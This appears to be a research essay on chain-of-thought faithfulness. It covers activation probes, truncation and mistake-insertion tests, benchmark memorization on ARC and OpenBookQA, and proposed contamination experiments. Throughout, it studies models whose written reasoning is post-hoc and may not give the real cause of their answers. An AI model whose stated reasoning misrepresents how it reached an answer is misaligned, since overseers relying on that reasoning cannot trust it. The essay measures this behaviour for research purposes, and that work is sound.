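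On MMLU, the activations and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, predictions from activations, forced answers and text all started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the predictions from activations and from text improved, with a result near zero meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the result was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

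On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the predictor was at least 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer from the beginning and never became less confident. On one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall its meaning and went through the options three times. The answers of smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 were generally harder to predict at the start.

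Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference between the two question sets to the kind of thinking each requires, mainly recall for MMLU and several steps of reasoning for GPQA-Diamond. Their experiment did not test whether the models recalled facts or the test questions themselves. MMLU is older, and copies of many of its questions are in public training data, so memorization could have contributed.

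Predicting an answer from activations can also be misleading, because the predictor may detect a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with computer-generated puzzles with several possible answers. They trained one predictor for the final answer and another for the next candidate the model would mention.

Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, its activations predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time but predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy in predicting the final answer was also at chance before any reasoning, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of the puzzles. It was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated its answer in the conclusion, but reached 85.7% one token before. High accuracy just before an answer appears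 is therefore poor evidence that the model had chosen it earlier.

On MMLU, by contrast, activations during Qwen3-8B's reasoning revealed the final answer more strongly than the next candidate. Han and colleagues can't say why, because they changed the model and method along with the questions. The puzzles required several steps and could not have been memorized, while Qwen3-8B could have known or memorized many of the MMLU answers.

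## How much of a low score could memorization account for, and how can a study check?

Memorized answers can probably account for only a small part of the low truncation scores on ARC and OpenBookQA. If the 2023 assistant had memorized as large a share of OpenBookQA as researchers found in the training data of GLaM, Google's 2021 model, its score on the remaining questions would still be only about 0.09, compared with 0.07 for the whole set. For the remaining questions in each set to match LogiQA's 0.26, the assistant would have to have memorized about 73% of OpenBookQA, 81% of ARC-Challenge and 92% of ARC-Easy.

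This estimate relies on another model's training data, so an experiment would be much better evidence. Researchers could train a model on a random half of the questions and see whether its answers to that half depend less on its reasoning than its answers to the other half. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect a moderate effect.

### One answer or a general habit

If the assistant remembered that the answer to the heat question is the steel spoon, its written reasoning probably did not decide that answer. This doesn't show that the assistant tends to reason post-hoc, because it might rely heavily on its reasoning for questions it has never seen.

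The 2023 assistant had an AOC of 0.02 on ARC-Easy and 0.44 on AQuA, so a researcher who tested it only on ARC-Easy would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from one who tested it only on AQuA.

The average for one set can also come from very different patterns. OpenBookQA's AOC of 0.07 could mean that the reasoning slightly affects most answers, or that the model guesses until the last sentence on about 11% of the questions and never changes its answer on the rest. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought for each question, which should be enough to distinguish these patterns, but they published only averages.

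*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence that a model's dependence on its reasoning varies with what it already knows. On tasks that mainly test knowledge, mistakes inserted into the reasoning had more effect in languages with less training text. On tasks that mainly test reasoning, the language made much less difference. The truncation results were less clear, since two of the three measures moved slightly the other way on the knowledge tasks. A model probably knows fewer facts in languages with less training text and has also seen fewer copies of test questions in them, so the result fits both knowledge and memorization as explanations for the science scores.

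Post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. If the assistant picks the spoon because it recalls that metals conduct heat, and then writes that metals conduct heat, the text correctly gives its reason. The same text would be misleading if the assistant had recalled the exam question instead, but a truncation test gives both cases the same score.

### How well do the tests identify individual cases?

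Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, checked whether tests like these can identify individual unfaithful chains of thought. They gave 378 questions to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 of the resulting chains as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers then compared these labels with the test results, treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

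They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of chains on which the test and the label agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows the published values averaged over the four models.

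| Questions | Kappa, truncation | Kappa, mistake insertion |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| AQuA | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biomedical | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Truncation did worse than chance in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and mistake insertion in 1. Mistake insertion worked best on AQuA, where each step of a calculation usually depends on the one before. Shen and colleagues suggest that on knowledge questions, a change to the reasoning often affects a minor step and doesn't change the answer. They did not test ARC or OpenBookQA, but the same problem seems likely there.

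The truncation test also classifies far more chains as unfaithful than the experts did. For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, it agreed with the experts' labels on only 35% of the chains. Together, the published agreement figures imply that about 87% of the chains failed the test, while the experts labeled about 39% unfaithful.

The experts saw only the text, so their labels can also be wrong. They wrote "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning" about one chain, which concerned an ethnic group that loves dancing. A model that remembered an ARC answer could write a clear explanation that the experts would label faithful. The low agreement may therefore reflect errors in the labels as well as in the tests.

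Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compared the written reasoning with a partial map of the model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, their method agreed with the experts' labels on 69% to 78% of chains, depending on the question set, while truncation agreed on 35% to 72%. But they trained their method on labels from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned how the experts judge text.

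### Estimating the effect of memorization

Suppose a model has memorized a share $m$ of the questions and never changes its answer on them. Each of these questions contributes zero to the AOC. The AOC is an average over all the sampled chains, so if $U$ is the measured score and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the score on the other questions,

$$U = m \times 0 + (1-m)\,U_{\text{rest}}, \qquad U_{\text{rest}} = \frac{U}{1-m}$$

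The overlap counts for GLaM give a rough value for $m$. On OpenBookQA, 20% of the questions were dirty, so the score on the rest would be 0.07 / 0.80, or about 0.09.

The same formula gives the share of questions that a model would have to memorize for the rest to reach some target score:

$$m = 1 - \frac{U}{U_{\text{target}}}$$

The table uses two targets: 0.12, the AOC of both MMLU and HellaSwag, and 0.26, the AOC of LogiQA.

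| Question set | Measured AOC | Dirty in GLaM's data (%) | AOC on the rest | Share needed for 0.12 (%) | Share needed for 0.26 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 20 | 0.09 | 42 | 73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 32 | 0.07 | 58 | 81 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 32 | 0.03 | 83 | 92 |

None of the published searches flagged more than about a third of any of these sets, so even the lower target seems unreachable.

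With the mistake-insertion scores, the shares needed to match LogiQA fall to 52% for OpenBookQA, 65% for ARC-Challenge and 77% for ARC-Easy. However, the assumption that a memorized answer never changes is less reasonable in that test, because an inserted mistake can override the answer.

### What could make the estimate wrong?

The estimate probably overstates memorization because it treats every dirty question as memorized. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, training on four copies of each question enabled the largest model to answer only about a third of the questions it would otherwise have missed. If the assistant memorized a third of the dirty OpenBookQA questions, the score on the rest would be only 0.075.

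Other errors could make an estimate of memorization too low. Anthropic's training data may have contained more copies than Google's. The GLaM counts cover only validation questions, and they leave out paraphrased copies and anything in the fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues warn that copies that omit or reword the answer could also raise scores.

The formula also assumes that the memorized questions would otherwise have been like the rest. If they were harder, memorization would have had a larger effect. Let $h$ be the AOC that these questions would have had if the model had not memorized them. The score for the whole set would then have been

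$$U_{\text{without}} = U + m h$$

If the dirty questions would have depended on reasoning as much as AQuA's do had their answers not been memorized, $h$ is 0.44. Without memorization, the scores would then have been about 0.16 for OpenBookQA, 0.19 for ARC-Challenge and 0.16 for ARC-Easy. Memorization would explain roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between these sets and LogiQA.

This is unlikely, because the other questions were easy for the assistant. Even if it got every dirty question right from memory, its overall accuracy without reasoning implies that it also got about 78% of the other OpenBookQA questions right, 82% of the other ARC-Challenge questions and 94% of the other ARC-Easy questions. The dirty questions would have to be far harder than these, and widely copied quiz questions are more likely to be easier.

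### A study that could separate the causes

A good study would start with a model whose training data is public. Wei and colleagues released all the data, code and intermediate versions for their Hubble models. But these models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and may be too weak to show the pattern seen on ARC. Olmo 3, which also has public training data, would probably be a better choice.

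Researchers would search the training data for each question, including paraphrased copies, and compare truncation scores between the questions they found ("dirty") and those they didn't ("clean"). They would also need to match the two groups on difficulty, since dirty questions may be easier.

Memorization raises the model's own no-CoT accuracy, so matching questions on that accuracy would hide the effect of memorization. It would pair a hard question that the model had memorized with one that was easy from the start, and both would have a low AOC.

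The researchers should therefore match the questions twice, first on the tested model's no-CoT accuracy and then on the accuracy of a similar model that trained on text without these questions. If dirty questions have a lower AOC only in the second comparison, memorization probably works by making the answer available immediately. If they also have a lower AOC in the first comparison, the model may be less likely to change memorized answers than answers it works out from known facts.

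In their study of internal features, Wang and colleagues kept only questions with matching answers. That filter would not work here because it would remove most of the changes that a truncation test counts.

Researchers could commission new science questions using the procedure that produced OpenBookQA. The model can't have memorized these, although it may know the facts behind them. The researchers should match the old and new questions for difficulty, measured by the accuracy of people or of a model that has seen neither set.

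Training copies of the model on different halves of the questions gives the clearest evidence about cause. Researchers would randomly split the clean questions into halves A and B, keeping questions about the same fact together. They would train one copy on A with its answers, a second on B with its answers, and a third on other science questions. For each question, they could then compare a copy that trained on it with a copy that did not. The third copy would show whether practice with science questions changes the scores even without memorization.

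To imitate exposure on the web, the researchers should mix the questions into ordinary text and vary the number of copies, for example from 1 to 16.

The results would also give a value for $h$. If memorization lowered the AOC by 0.10 on memorized questions, a model that had memorized 20% of a benchmark in ordinary training would have an AOC about 0.02 lower on the whole benchmark.

| Comparison | If memorized answers cause the low scores | If easy questions cause them |
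|---|---|---|
| Dirty and clean questions that are equally hard for a model that has seen neither | Lower AOC on the dirty questions | Similar AOC |
| Old and new questions, matched in the same way | Higher AOC on the new questions | Similarly low AOC |
| Trained and untrained halves | Clearly lower AOC on the trained half | AOC near zero on both halves |

The training experiment must use clean questions. If the original model had already memorized many of the answers, further training would change little, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the questions were easy.

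For models with secret training data, the researchers would need another way to identify memorized questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes giving a model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it reproduces the rest or gives the right answer. For the heat question, the model would see only "Which of these would let the". If it continued with "most heat travel through?" and the original options, it had very likely memorized the question. Failure to do so would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because six words may not be enough for the model to recall the rest.

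### How many questions would the study need?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the expected effect. The simplest outcome to use here is whether the answer changes when the researchers remove all of the reasoning. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of dirty and clean questions on which it does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

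$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Very strong memorization would be easy to detect. Suppose the answer changes on 10% of ARC-Challenge questions overall but never on the 32% that are dirty. It must then change on nearly 15% of the clean questions, and about 46 questions in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

Detecting a more moderate difference, such as 5% against 10%, takes about 430 questions in each group. If DCLM-baseline's overlap rates applied, the ARC-Challenge test set would have about 380 dirty questions and 790 clean ones. The large clean group makes up for the smaller dirty group, so the study would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. OpenBookQA would have only 78 dirty test questions, so the chance would be about 40%.

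The training experiment needs fewer questions because it tests each question on both the trained and untrained copies. Suppose removing the reasoning changes only the untrained copy's answer on 7% of questions, and only the trained copy's answer on 2%. About 280 questions would then be enough to detect the difference.

The calculation should count questions, not chains of thought, even if a study samples 100 chains per question. Chains for the same question tend to lead to the same answer, so adding more mainly makes the result for that question more precise.

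### What should a paper report?

Researchers still use these tests. *CASE* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning more faithful and measures the method's success partly by truncating the reasoning and by replacing it with an ellipsis. It treats a higher score on either test as greater faithfulness.

To help readers judge whether memorized or easy questions lowered the scores, a paper that uses ARC or OpenBookQA should report:

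- accuracy with and without reasoning on the same questions, along with the same-answer rate
- the number of questions and a confidence interval for each score
- the share of questions found in the training data, or the result of a memorization check if the data is secret
- whether the developers fine-tuned the model on either dataset's official training questions
- separate scores for dirty and clean questions, where possible

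Confidence intervals matter because the differences are often small. *CASE* uses 500 samples. At that size, a 10% rate of changed answers would have a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, notes that a 2-point accuracy gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* used CoDeC to check every benchmark for contamination before comparing reasoning methods. On ARC or OpenBookQA, this check would need a second step, because a high CoDeC score can come from the official training questions alone.

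Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts written reasoning:

1. Show that the model is significantly more accurate with the reasoning than with the question alone.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The accuracy requirement needs a minimum gain as well as a significance test. Reasoning raised the assistant's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.28 points. If the answers with and without reasoning differed in correctness on 8% of the 1,172 test questions, that gain would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.006), even though the assistant could still answer 88% of the questions immediately. Researchers should decide before the experiment how large a gain would make the test informative.

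If the reasoning always ends by stating the answer, Garcia recommends repeating the test without that statement. But the replacement text can itself change the model's answers. When Garcia used a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. On ARC, researchers would replace a sentence such as "The correct answer is (B)" after checking that the new text doesn't change the answers.

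### When to use newer or generated questions

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination with the test questions from contamination with a benchmark's training examples. A model that has seen three school math problems may have to reason through a fourth. After 10,000 similar problems, it may be able to complete the next one by following a familiar pattern. Writing new ARC-style questions rules out recall of the exact question, but not the effect of practice on thousands of similar ones.

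To find out whether a model's reasoning affects its answers when it needs to reason, researchers should use problems that it can't solve immediately. Generated problems work well because researchers can add steps until the model's accuracy without chain-of-thought is low, as Lanham and colleagues could with addition. But results on generated arithmetic may not apply to science questions, so a study should include more than one kind of problem.

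Researchers studying how models explain answers that depend on recalled facts need science questions written after the model's training data ends. They should keep some of these questions private so that later models can't train on them. Older sets such as ARC and OpenBookQA are still useful for direct comparison with the 2023 results. They are also useful for studying contamination, since researchers can look up which questions appear in public training data.
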